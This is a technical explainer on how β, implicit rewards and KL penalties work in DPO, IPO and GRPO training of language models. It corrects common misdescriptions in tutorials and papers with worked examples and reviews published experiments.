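The example in EasyDeL's docstring sets β to 0.2, twice the default, and selects the IPO loss. With IPO, doubling β halves the target margin, from 5 to 2.5. A user who copied the example to make the model follow the preferences more strongly would get a smaller change than with the default.

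The documentation of one small training project recommends β between 0.2 and 0.5 for a stronger preference signal and "more aggressive alignment". A guide to a DPO trainer on the same hosting service correctly states that a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference, and it attributes a stronger preference signal to a *lower* β.

Thinking Machines, the company behind the training service Tinker, has made its documentation of β clearer. An earlier guide was vague, suggesting that users start at 0.1 and adjust from there. By May 2026, the company's page on DPO described β as controlling "preference strength" and added that "higher = more conservative", since "strength" alone leaves the direction unclear. One of its tutorials instead calls β a "KL penalty coefficient (higher = more conservative updates)".

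"Strength" appears in correct, vague and inverted explanations alike:

| Source | Description of what β controls | Stated effect of a higher β |
|---|---|---|
| Smol course | "strength of preference optimization" | Further from the reference |
| Wolfe | "strength of preference alignment" | Further at first, closer after the correction |
| Hugging Face, TRL documentation | "strength of the preference signal" | None beside the phrase; closer in the list of settings |
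| Thinking Machines | "preference strength" | Closer |

The smol course and the original version of Wolfe's article invert the effect of β. TRL's description of the loss and the earlier Tinker guide are only vague, and a reader who already understands β could use either without being misled.

### Research papers and a long guide

The inverted account has also reached research papers, where it can affect how a method is designed or an experiment is interpreted. *SP²DPO*, from January 2026, connects β to the KL constraint when describing the derivation. The next sentence, which begins "Practically", gives the inverted reading, in which a larger β means stronger updates and a smaller β means tighter anchoring.

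The method is based on that reading. Language models score each pair from 0 to 1 on the size of the difference between the two responses, and again on confidence that the label is right. The method multiplies the two scores and converts the product into a β between 0.03 and 0.3. A clear factual error with a size of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 gets a β of about 0.22. A doubtful difference in style, with scores of 0.2 and 0.5, gets about 0.06. The larger β is meant to make the clear error influence the model more.

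Early in training, a higher β does produce stronger updates. When both margins are zero, a pair with β = 0.3 has ten times the gradient weight of a pair with β = 0.03. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so it does not remove this difference between pairs. But the high-β pair's weight falls faster as its margin grows. When both log-ratio margins reach 11, the low-β pair has the greater weight, at 0.0125 against 0.0107. The low-β pair also needs ten times the margin to reach the same predicted preference. "Stronger updates" therefore fairly describes high β at the start of training, but "tighter anchoring" does not fairly describe low β. The pairs that the annotating models labeled with the least confidence have the loosest constraint and can keep influencing training for longest.

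*SP²DPO* nevertheless resembles β-DPO, by Wu, Xie and colleagues, which also raises β when the gap between responses is wide, but for the opposite reason, to restrain the updates. The two methods measure the gap differently, so they will not always treat a pair the same way. Still, if giving wide-gap pairs a high β worked well, that would not show which explanation was right.

Pollanen, also writing in January 2026, states the inversion more directly, saying that in common derivations and implementations β is "inversely related to the effective strength of staying close to the reference policy". In the derivation of DPO, β is the weight on the KL penalty, so a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Pollanen calls a larger β "higher alignment pressure" because of the supposed inverse relation.

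That name affects the interpretation of the results, though not the measurements themselves. Mistral-7B had positive scores on test questions about output format, sycophancy and negation at the lowest β, 0.0005, while its logic score first became positive at 0.008. Pollanen suggests that surface compliance is easier than deep reasoning, as though the model needed more pressure to learn logic. But 0.0005 is the loosest constraint in the experiment, so the result could equally mean that logic suffered when the model was free to move too far. Pollanen also compares lowering β from 0.02 to 0.01 during training to cooling a material, but lowering β loosens the constraint.

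*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, from June 2026, bases its inverted account on the margin that each β requires. It pairs a large β with "need large margin" and "policy moves aggressively", and a small β with "small margin suffices" and "policy stays close to reference". The first step of this reasoning is wrong, because a larger β needs a *smaller* margin to reach any given value of the loss.

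The guide also contradicts itself, because its warning about very small values of β correctly describes them as a weak constraint. A reader looking for advice on β could therefore find the correct account or the inverted one, depending on the page.

### Sources with the right direction

Correct explanations are not hard to find. In September 2024, documentation from Anyscale, a company that sells computing infrastructure for AI, explained that a higher β produces a model closer to the reference. It described β as "controlling the amount of regularization", which is less ambiguous than "strength" because regularization means constraining a model. It also said that the reference model "is ignored as beta tends to zero", which is true of the optimal policy but not of every training run.

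OpenAI's guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (18 June 2025) states that β can range from 0 to 2 in the company's paid training service. Values near 2 make the model "more conservative", while values near 0 encourage "aggressive adaptation". The guide explains that a larger β makes the loss saturate at smaller differences in log-probability, which leads to smaller updates. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* reverses this step.

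OpenAI's guide recommends a β of around 1 as a starting point for most uses, but its sample code sets β to 0.1. Someone who copies the code gets a much looser constraint than the guide recommends.

Some recent papers also get the direction right. *TrueBrief* (January 2026), on summarisation with small models, associates lower β with "more aggressive updates" and higher β with more controlled ones. It compared five values from 0.2 to 0.6 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and chose 0.5, which scored best for faithfulness to the source text. The scores differed by less than 0.02, so they are weak evidence that a tighter constraint helped.

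The main claim of *GAW-PO* (October 2026) depends on the direction of β's effect. The method is a variant of DPO that reduces the penalty on parts of a rejected response that resemble good behaviour. Standard DPO worked best at a β of around 0.02 and deteriorated quickly below that, while the new method kept improving as β fell. The paper concludes that its method tolerates much larger departures from the reference model. A reader who had learned the inverted account would conclude instead that the method works best when training barely changes the model.

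An explanation can also get the effect of β right but give the wrong reason for it. A notebook from Sebastian Raschka's LLMs-from-scratch repository, which another site has reposted as *A brief introduction to DPO*, correctly states that increasing β decreases the divergence between the policy and the reference model, but explains this by saying that a larger β "reduces the impact" of their difference in log-probabilities on the loss. In fact, β multiplies that difference, so a larger β increases its impact. Moving the log-ratio margin from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.05 at β = 0.1 and by 0.22 at β = 0.5. With a larger β, the policy stays closer to the reference model because a smaller change achieves the same reduction in loss. A student who noticed the multiplication but didn't know why the policy stays closer might reverse the notebook's conclusion along with its reasoning and arrive at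 the inverted account.

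## Which common one-sentence descriptions of these methods mislead?

Tutorials often sum up a training method in one sentence, such as "DPO has no reward model" or "GRPO ranks responses". Most of these sentences oversimplify the method rather than state the opposite of the truth. They do harm when they change what practitioners monitor, which data they collect or which method they choose. The two most likely to do harm are "DPO makes the chosen response more likely" and "DPO gives the same result as RLHF".

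### "DPO has no reward model"

PyImageSearch's tutorial *Fine Tuning SmolVLM for Human Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* says that DPO "eliminates the reward model", and Hugging Face's smol course describes it as "skipping the reward model". This is accurate enough for setting up a training run, because TRL's DPO trainer has no setting for a separate reward model.

Even without a separate reward model, DPO gives every response an implicit reward, defined by the policy and the reference model. Lambert calls this point "often misunderstood", yet opens the same chapter by attributing DPO's simplicity partly to its "lack of a reward model".

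Someone who takes "DPO has no reward model" literally may overlook a useful diagnostic. Hugging Face's TRL library logs the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses, along with the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. On pairs held out of training, that share measures how well the model has learned the preferences, as it would for an ordinary reward model. The rewards are comparable only within a prompt, because the derivation leaves out a term, β log Z(x), that depends on the prompt. If a response to one prompt has an implicit reward of 0.3 and a response to another has 0.1, that doesn't mean the first response is better.

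The implicit reward may also be less accurate than a separate model's. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) explain that a reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy assigns probabilities token by token, so it has to account for how each partial response will turn out. They construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this has an error of roughly (k log d)/n, while DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, that is 69/n against 1,000/n, ignoring constants. In a small experiment with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the separate reward model did better when data was scarce.

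A better sentence is: "DPO trains no separate reward model, because the policy and the reference model together act as one."

### "DPO makes the chosen response more likely"

The smol course teaches that DPO trains a model to "increase the likelihood of the preferred response" and decrease that of the rejected one. The gradient has a term for each of these changes, but the loss depends only on the log-ratio margin between the two responses. The next table shows two possible results of training on one pair with β = 0.1.

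| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Result A | 0.70 | 0.007 | 0.293 | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| Result B | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 4.6 | 0.49 |

In both results the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in result B the chosen response's probability has fallen by three quarters, and the model now usually produces a response that nobody compared with any other.

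Wolfe is more careful, writing that DPO increases the probability of chosen responses relative to the reference policy, but this can still be false. In result B, the chosen response is a quarter as likely as under the reference policy.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". It occurred even when they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

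To pick a word, a model scores each candidate by taking the dot product of an internal vector for the text so far and a vector for the candidate. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents agreement. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then (1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both. These numbers are invented, but Razin and colleagues derive the same mechanism for real models.

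They also found it in safety training. They took two chat models, had each write two responses to unsafe prompts, and used DPO to teach the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal over another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

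With other data, the textbook description holds. Razin and colleagues scored pairs by how similar the two responses looked to the model internally, then trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen responses became less likely when the pairs were very similar and more likely when they were very different. Keeping only the least similar 5% of refusal pairs prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen response likely, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also used such a term and reports that it largely suppressed displacement.

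Displacement is common, but its effect on quality is harder to establish. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell in a model with 410 million parameters, even as the model got better at separating them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO harmed performance in mathematics and reasoning. Displacement is a plausible cause, because few responses to these problems are correct, so probability that leaves a correct answer will probably go to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has worked well there.

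In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) tracked individual responses while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became less likely still in each of the next three. The DPO model beat the original model in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. A model trained with a modified loss that resists this displacement stayed close to 51% throughout. But after a single pass, models trained with the two losses performed about equally well on standard benchmarks, even though DPO had displaced more probability. The DPO runs used a β of 0.01, which is a loose constraint, so a tighter one might have slowed the decline.

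A falling loss and a widening margin are compatible with result B in the table. Practitioners can tell A from B by checking the logged implicit reward of the chosen responses, which is negative when those responses have become less likely than under the reference model. If this reward keeps falling, the remedies are to stop earlier, remove pairs of near-identical responses or add a supervised term.

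Hugging Face's TRL documentation describes DPO well. According to it, DPO usually widens the margin between chosen and rejected responses by making the rejected ones less likely, not by making the chosen ones more likely. A shorter version would be "DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, but both can become less likely."

### "DPO gives the same result as RLHF"

Wolfe writes that DPO "yields a policy that solves the same objective" as RLHF. The smol course goes further and promises "comparable or better results". Wolfe's statement is a theorem, and it depends on several assumptions:

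- People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF normally makes this assumption too, as Nguyen (2025), in *LLM Alignment*, points out, so a violation may mislead both methods without separating them.
- The policy can represent the optimal distribution over responses, and RLHF's reward model can represent the true reward.
- The comparisons cover the responses that the policy might produce.
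- Both methods reach their exact optimum, with enough data to reveal the true preference rates.

Real language models have a limited number of parameters, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this alone can break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF, even with unlimited clean data. In its example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy starts by choosing each a third of the time. The policy has a single parameter, which can raise the probability of A only by lowering that of B, and vice versa. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO fits them by making A more likely, which makes B, the best response, less likely. With β at 1, the probabilities become about 0.67 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.24 for C, and the average reward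 falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move the parameter the other way, because B has a higher reward than A.

Shi and colleagues worked out which method has the better optimum when one model or the other is too limited:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
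| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an online version of DPO that trains on the policy's own new responses. When they weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they weakened the reward model instead, online DPO did better.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that equivalence also requires RLHF's optimal policy to favour the response people prefer. Suppose 56% of people prefer A to B, a reward difference of about 0.25, but the reference model makes B 100 times as likely as A. At β = 0.1, RLHF's optimal margin is 2.5, which multiplies the odds of A by about 12, so B remains about eight times as likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods have different objectives in such cases. But when the labels reflect the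 true preference rate, DPO's optimal margin is also 2.5. The methods therefore seem to share an optimum even when this condition fails, and the condition seems to determine only whether that optimum favours the response people prefer.

The example does show how the training log can mislead. TRL's accuracy figure counts a pair as correct when the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, which measures improvement over the reference model. It would count this pair as correct even though the model still usually answers B. Comparing the two responses' log-probabilities, or reading samples, shows which response the model favours.

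The assumption about coverage matters most when choosing between offline training, on a fixed set of responses, and online training. Cho observes in *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* that a loss on fixed pairs doesn't train a model to make the good responses more likely than arbitrary text outside the dataset. Cho recommends drawing new pairs from the current model as often as the labelling budget allows, but offers no experiments. The post also prints the DPO loss with the wrong sign, so minimising it would favour the rejected response, but this error doesn't affect the argument about where the pairs should come from.

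*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) supports Cho's concern but also shows an advantage of DPO. It compares models trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chatbot replies, using either offline DPO or RLHF with GRPO. As the DPO model moved away from the reference model, it became steadily better at telling good responses from bad ones in held-out pairs, but its own responses improved and then got worse. The RLHF model's responses kept improving over the range tested. Close to the reference model, however, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. The experiment therefore favours DPO for a small adjustment and online training for a larger one. It covers only one dataset, and He and colleagues were arguing for a method that combines the two.

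Other comparisons depend on the quality of the reward signal. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Tülu 2 models in which RLHF with a good reward model beat DPO. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper partly to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three passes. The smol course's "comparable or better" therefore fits some experiments but is a poor general prediction.

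A comparison can also give the online method extra information. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), offline DPO at low β often broke the required output format, while GRPO always followed it, even without a KL penalty. But GRPO received a reward of −1 for every malformed output, while DPO learned only from fixed pairs. The result shows that checking outputs during training helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of online data.

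Online DPO falls between RLHF and offline DPO. Shi and colleagues prove that it can outperform both when the policy and the reward model have the same limitations, but that it can't always make up for a policy that is too limited. Developers still test the options case by case. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares offline DPO, online DPO and several ways of combining them.

Someone who believes DPO and RLHF are interchangeable will pick DPO because it is cheaper. That choice is reasonable with fixed preference pairs and a small budget, but it could leave a good reward model or automatic checker unused. A better description is "Under ideal conditions DPO and RLHF have the same best policy, but in practice either can do better."

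### "IPO is DPO plus a regularisation term"

PyImageSearch explains that IPO "builds on DPO by adding a regularization term" that keeps the model near a reference. DPO's loss already contains the reference model, and IPO's loss doesn't contain DPO's. With m for the log-ratio margin, the two are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\beta m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

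The IPO formula comes from *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey. It is the version given earlier multiplied by β², so its target margin is still 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the losses behave like this:

| Margin | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 20.25 |

DPO always rewards a wider margin. IPO penalises any margin above 5 as well as any below it.

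The difference comes from what each method is designed to maximise. IPO is derived from a general objective, the average of some function Ψ of the probability p that people prefer the policy's response, minus β times the KL divergence. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, this objective leads to RLHF and DPO. The log-odds are 2.2 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, and they become infinite when everyone agrees, so DPO then has no finite target margin. IPO instead uses p itself, which never exceeds 1. The "identity" in IPO's name is the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged, but PyImageSearch describes it as an "identity constraint" added to the DPO loss.

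The tutorial is right that IPO's inventors wanted to prevent overfitting, and the survey reports that IPO avoided it in a synthetic experiment where DPO did not. The tutorial's claim that IPO also prevents "model collapse" is too strong. When Razin and colleagues repeated their one-word experiments with IPO, the preferred word again lost probability.

A reader who expects a term added to the DPO loss may look for its coefficient, or assume that setting the coefficient to zero recovers DPO. In TRL, choosing `ipo` replaces the DPO loss. DPO with a supervised fine-tuning term, which TRL also supports, fits the tutorial's description much better.

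The choice of loss may not matter much to the final model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. But anyone who uses IPO needs to know about its target margin to tune β or interpret the logs. The description "IPO replaces DPO's loss with one that aims for a fixed margin" mentions the margin and is as short as the usual one.

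### "GRPO ranks responses" and "GRPO was introduced with DeepSeek-R1"

In PyImageSearch's account of GRPO, the responses to a prompt "are ranked", and training makes the higher-ranked ones more likely. GRPO does judge each response against others for the same prompt. But because it standardises the scores, the distances between them matter as well as their order. These two groups of four responses show the difference:

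| | Worst | Third | Second | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, group 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Advantages, group 1 | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | +1.70 |
| Scores, group 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Advantages, group 2 | −1.70 | +0.28 | +0.57 | +0.85 |

The order is the same in both groups, but training discourages the second-best response in group 1 and encourages it in group 2.

This affects how a developer designs a reward. A true ranking method would treat a partly correct answer the same whether it scored 0.3 or 0.9, as long as its score stayed between those of a wrong answer and a right one. Under GRPO, the choice of score can determine whether training makes partly correct answers more or less common.

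PyImageSearch also recommends GRPO for "tasks where scalar rewards are hard to define". This is backwards, because GRPO needs a numerical score for every response. Someone who has only comparisons between responses can use DPO or train a reward model first. A better sentence is "GRPO scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average."

The same tutorial states that GRPO was "first introduced in DeepSeek-R1" (January 2025). GRPO first appeared in DeepSeekMath in February 2024, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024 also describes its use. The wrong date doesn't affect training runs. At most, the link with DeepSeek-R1 might lead readers to think that GRPO works only with automatic checks, when it can also use a reward model.

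### When is a short version good enough?

Beginners can't absorb a list of assumptions before running a first example, so a tutorial that began with one would lose many of them. Lambert thinks DPO's greatest impact was making it easier to experiment with post-training, and simple explanations surely helped. The descriptions "no reward model" and "makes the chosen response more likely" are adequate for someone who trains for a single pass over pairs of clearly different responses with a library's default settings.

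Most of these descriptions can be made accurate by adding a few words. "No reward model" can become "no separate reward model." Saying that DPO makes the chosen response "more likely than the rejected one," rather than just "more likely," would prepare readers for training logs in which the probabilities of both responses fall. The claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent is the hardest to correct briefly, and it is also the one readers are most likely to use when choosing a method. A tutorial could leave it out, since readers don't need it to run either method.

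## When does the KL penalty in the code differ from the one in the paper?

The penalty differs when the code estimates the KL divergence correctly but updates the model with the wrong gradient. GRPO is the best-known case. Its objective penalises the divergence of the policy from the reference model, but the usual code uses the gradient of the reverse, the divergence of the reference model from the policy. Another way of coding the penalty has no effect on average. Both mistakes come from assuming that a formula that estimates the divergence well is also a good loss function.

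### Three estimates of the same number

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas for estimating the KL divergence from responses that the policy has generated. Let δ be a sampled response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The formulas are:

$$k_1 = -\log\delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log\delta$$

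The average of k1 over the policy's responses is the KL divergence by definition. But k1 is negative for some responses and positive for others, so a small sample can give a poor estimate or even a negative one. k2 is never negative and varies much less when the two models are close, but its average is not exactly the KL divergence. k3 adds δ − 1 to k1. This term averages zero, so the estimate stays correct on average, and it offsets much of the variation in k1 and keeps k3 from ever being negative.

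In the earlier yes-or-no example, the reference model assigns each answer a probability of 0.5, and the policy assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9. The true KL divergence is 0.37.

| Formula | Value when the policy says yes | Value when it says no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. When their means were a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the typical error on a single sample was 20 times the true divergence for k1 and 1.4 times for k3. When the means were a full standard deviation apart, the typical error was 2 times the true divergence for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and the average of k2 was off by 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

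That conclusion fails for some pairs of distributions. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy distribution much narrower than the reference. In four runs of 10,000 samples, the standard deviation of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 27, while that of k1 stayed near 0.7.

Schulman's note is about estimating the value of the KL divergence. It mentions reinforcement learning only to say that KL is often used there as a "diagnostic", and it doesn't discuss gradients. Zhang (2025), in *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens*, points out that the note doesn't cover the training of language models. Yet people who write penalties rely on the note. Lambert, in *Q&A 2*, calls it "essential lore for anyone touching a KL penalty" and describes the formulas by their variance and sign. *Three ways to estimate the KL penalty* (2026), a tutorial in Chinese,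 recommends k3 by default because it is unbiased, never negative and has lower variance than k1. The tutorial also credits Schulman with measuring how the formulas affect final reward, but the note includes no such measurement.

### From a good estimate to a wrong gradient

To penalise divergence, training needs the gradient of the average, not just the average. A change to the policy affects the average in two ways. It changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often each response comes up. The gradient therefore has two terms:

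$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

When programmers put the KL estimate k in the loss, the software treats each sampled response as fixed text and differentiates k, which gives only the ∇k term of the gradient. When they put k in the reward, they subtract it as a plain number that the reinforcement learning algorithm multiplies by ∇log π, which gives only the other term, k∇log π. Either placement is correct only if the term it omits averages zero.

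One fact settles most of the cases. The policy's probabilities always add up to one, so their total has no gradient, and the average of ∇log π is therefore zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi] = \sum_y \pi\,\frac{\nabla\pi}{\pi} = \nabla\sum_y \pi = 0$$

For k1, ∇k is simply ∇log π, because the reference model is frozen. So k1 in loss has an expected gradient of zero. It adds noise to training but no penalty, and the reference model has no influence on the update at all. For the same reason, k1 in reward loses nothing by leaving out the ∇k term, and gives the correct gradient:

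$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi\right]$$

Differentiating k2 gives the expression inside those brackets, so using k2 in the loss is also correct, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.

Differentiating k3 gives (1 − δ)∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and δ turns an average over the policy's responses into one over the reference model's:

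$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k_3] = -\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. The term "reverse KL" is ambiguous in this literature. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses it for the swapped version, while Liu and colleagues use it for the intended one.

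Tang and Munos also show that the penalty from k3 in loss is accidental. Multiplying the extra term δ − 1 by any constant λ leaves the estimate correct on average but multiplies the gradient by λ. The entire penalty therefore comes from a term that could be dropped without biasing the estimate.

The swapped divergence is still a penalty that is smallest when the policy equals the reference model. It mainly penalises the policy for no longer giving responses that the reference model would give, whereas the intended divergence penalises it for giving responses that the reference model would not. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the direction as a design choice. Tang and Munos call the k3 implementation a bug, because its users meant to penalise the other direction.

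The direction of the KL penalty affects which policy is best. Suppose the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. At β = 1, the best policy outputs "yes" 73% of the time under the intended penalty and 71% under the swapped one. At β = 0.1, the figures are 99.995% and 95%.

### How large is the error?

A policy with two possible answers needs only one parameter, the logit (the log-odds of yes). The next table gives the average gradient of each penalty with respect to the logit, before multiplying by β. Where the gradient is positive, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference probability of 0.5.

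| Policy's probability of yes | Intended (k1 in reward, k2 in loss) | k3 in loss | k1 in loss | k3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0 | −0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.400 | 0 | −0.202 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.490 | 0 | −0.445 |

When the k3 estimate of the KL penalty is used directly as a loss term, its expected gradient is almost right while the policy stays near the reference model, but the error grows as the policy moves away. Suppose there are two possible outputs and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.9, the gradient is about twice as large as the true KL gradient, and at 0.99 it is nearly eleven times as large.

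The pull from k3 is very uneven across responses, which these averages don't show. When the policy answers yes with probability 0.99, about 99% of k3's average gradient comes from the answer no. If the policy writes 16 responses to the prompt, there is an 85% chance that all of them say yes, and the pull from k3 is then slightly weaker than the intended one. When a no appears, it contributes −49 times ∇log π, compared with −3.9 times under the intended penalty. Liu and colleagues describe the same imbalance: the constraint levels off for responses the policy favours and can explode for those it almost never gives. A real model has so many possible responses that most of these rare ones never appear in a sample, so in practice k3 in loss could easily be the looser constraint.

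The negative numbers for k3 in reward mean that this "penalty" pushes the policy away from the reference model. When the policy's probability of yes is 0.9, k3 is 0.14 for yes and 2.39 for no. Subtracting k3 therefore lowers the reward for the rare answer far more than for the common one, so training makes the rare answer even rarer.

k1 works in the reward because it can be negative. Its value for no is −1.61, and subtracting that raises the reward for the answer the policy gives too seldom. *MDPO* (2025), a method for training diffusion language models (which fill in masked text instead of writing left to right), avoids k1 on the grounds that it might reward the model for "negative divergences". That would be a flaw in a value on a chart, but a reward needs those negative values to restore the balance.

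### What per-token code leaves out

So far each response has counted as a single choice. Real responses have many tokens, and each token affects which ones are likely to follow. The full gradient therefore credits each token with the log-ratios of all later tokens as well as its own:

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_t)\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s)}\right]$$

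Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Code that computes a separate KL loss for each token keeps only the part where s equals t.

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the policy and the reference model both give each a probability of 0.5. After A, the two models also assign the same probabilities to the second token. After B, the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.37. The policy could reduce its overall divergence by choosing B less often, and the full gradient of that divergence with respect to the logit for B is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.09. A per-token loss has zero gradient with respect to that logit, because the two models assign the same probabilities to the first token.

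k1 in reward includes this missing part if the code adds up the penalty over the whole response. k2 in loss does not, if the code applies it token by token. Liu and colleagues prove that the two have the same gradient, but their proof treats the whole response as one action. Per-token k3 in loss is odder still. Tang and Munos note that it measures the swapped divergence at each position but takes the preceding text from the policy, so it isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

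The derivations also assume that the responses come from the current policy. Developers often make several updates from one batch, so the later updates use samples from a slightly older policy. To correct for this, the code has to weight each sample by how much its probability has changed since it was generated. Liu and colleagues found that implementations commonly apply this correction to the reward but omit it for a KL term in the loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues worked out which weights each version of the penalty needs. Older samples can also bias the KL estimate itself. PyTorch warns in its TorchRL documentation that k3 is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution it is scoring.

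### Experiments near the reference model and far from it

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the right answer. At β = 0.001, putting k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at the same KL divergence as using the intended gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two gradients to point in nearly the same direction. Putting k1 in the loss did worst at every value of β, because the policy had to drift further from the reference to reach the same reward.

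They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The two models started far apart, and the KL term was the whole objective instead of a small correction to a reward. Training with the intended per-token gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while putting k3 in the loss made little progress. Including the effect on later tokens worked even better, especially with techniques to reduce noise.

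Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on 7,300 mathematics problems, using only fresh samples and setting β to 0.5. These are the average benchmark scores:

| Penalty | 7B, maths | 7B, general | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
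| k3 in loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

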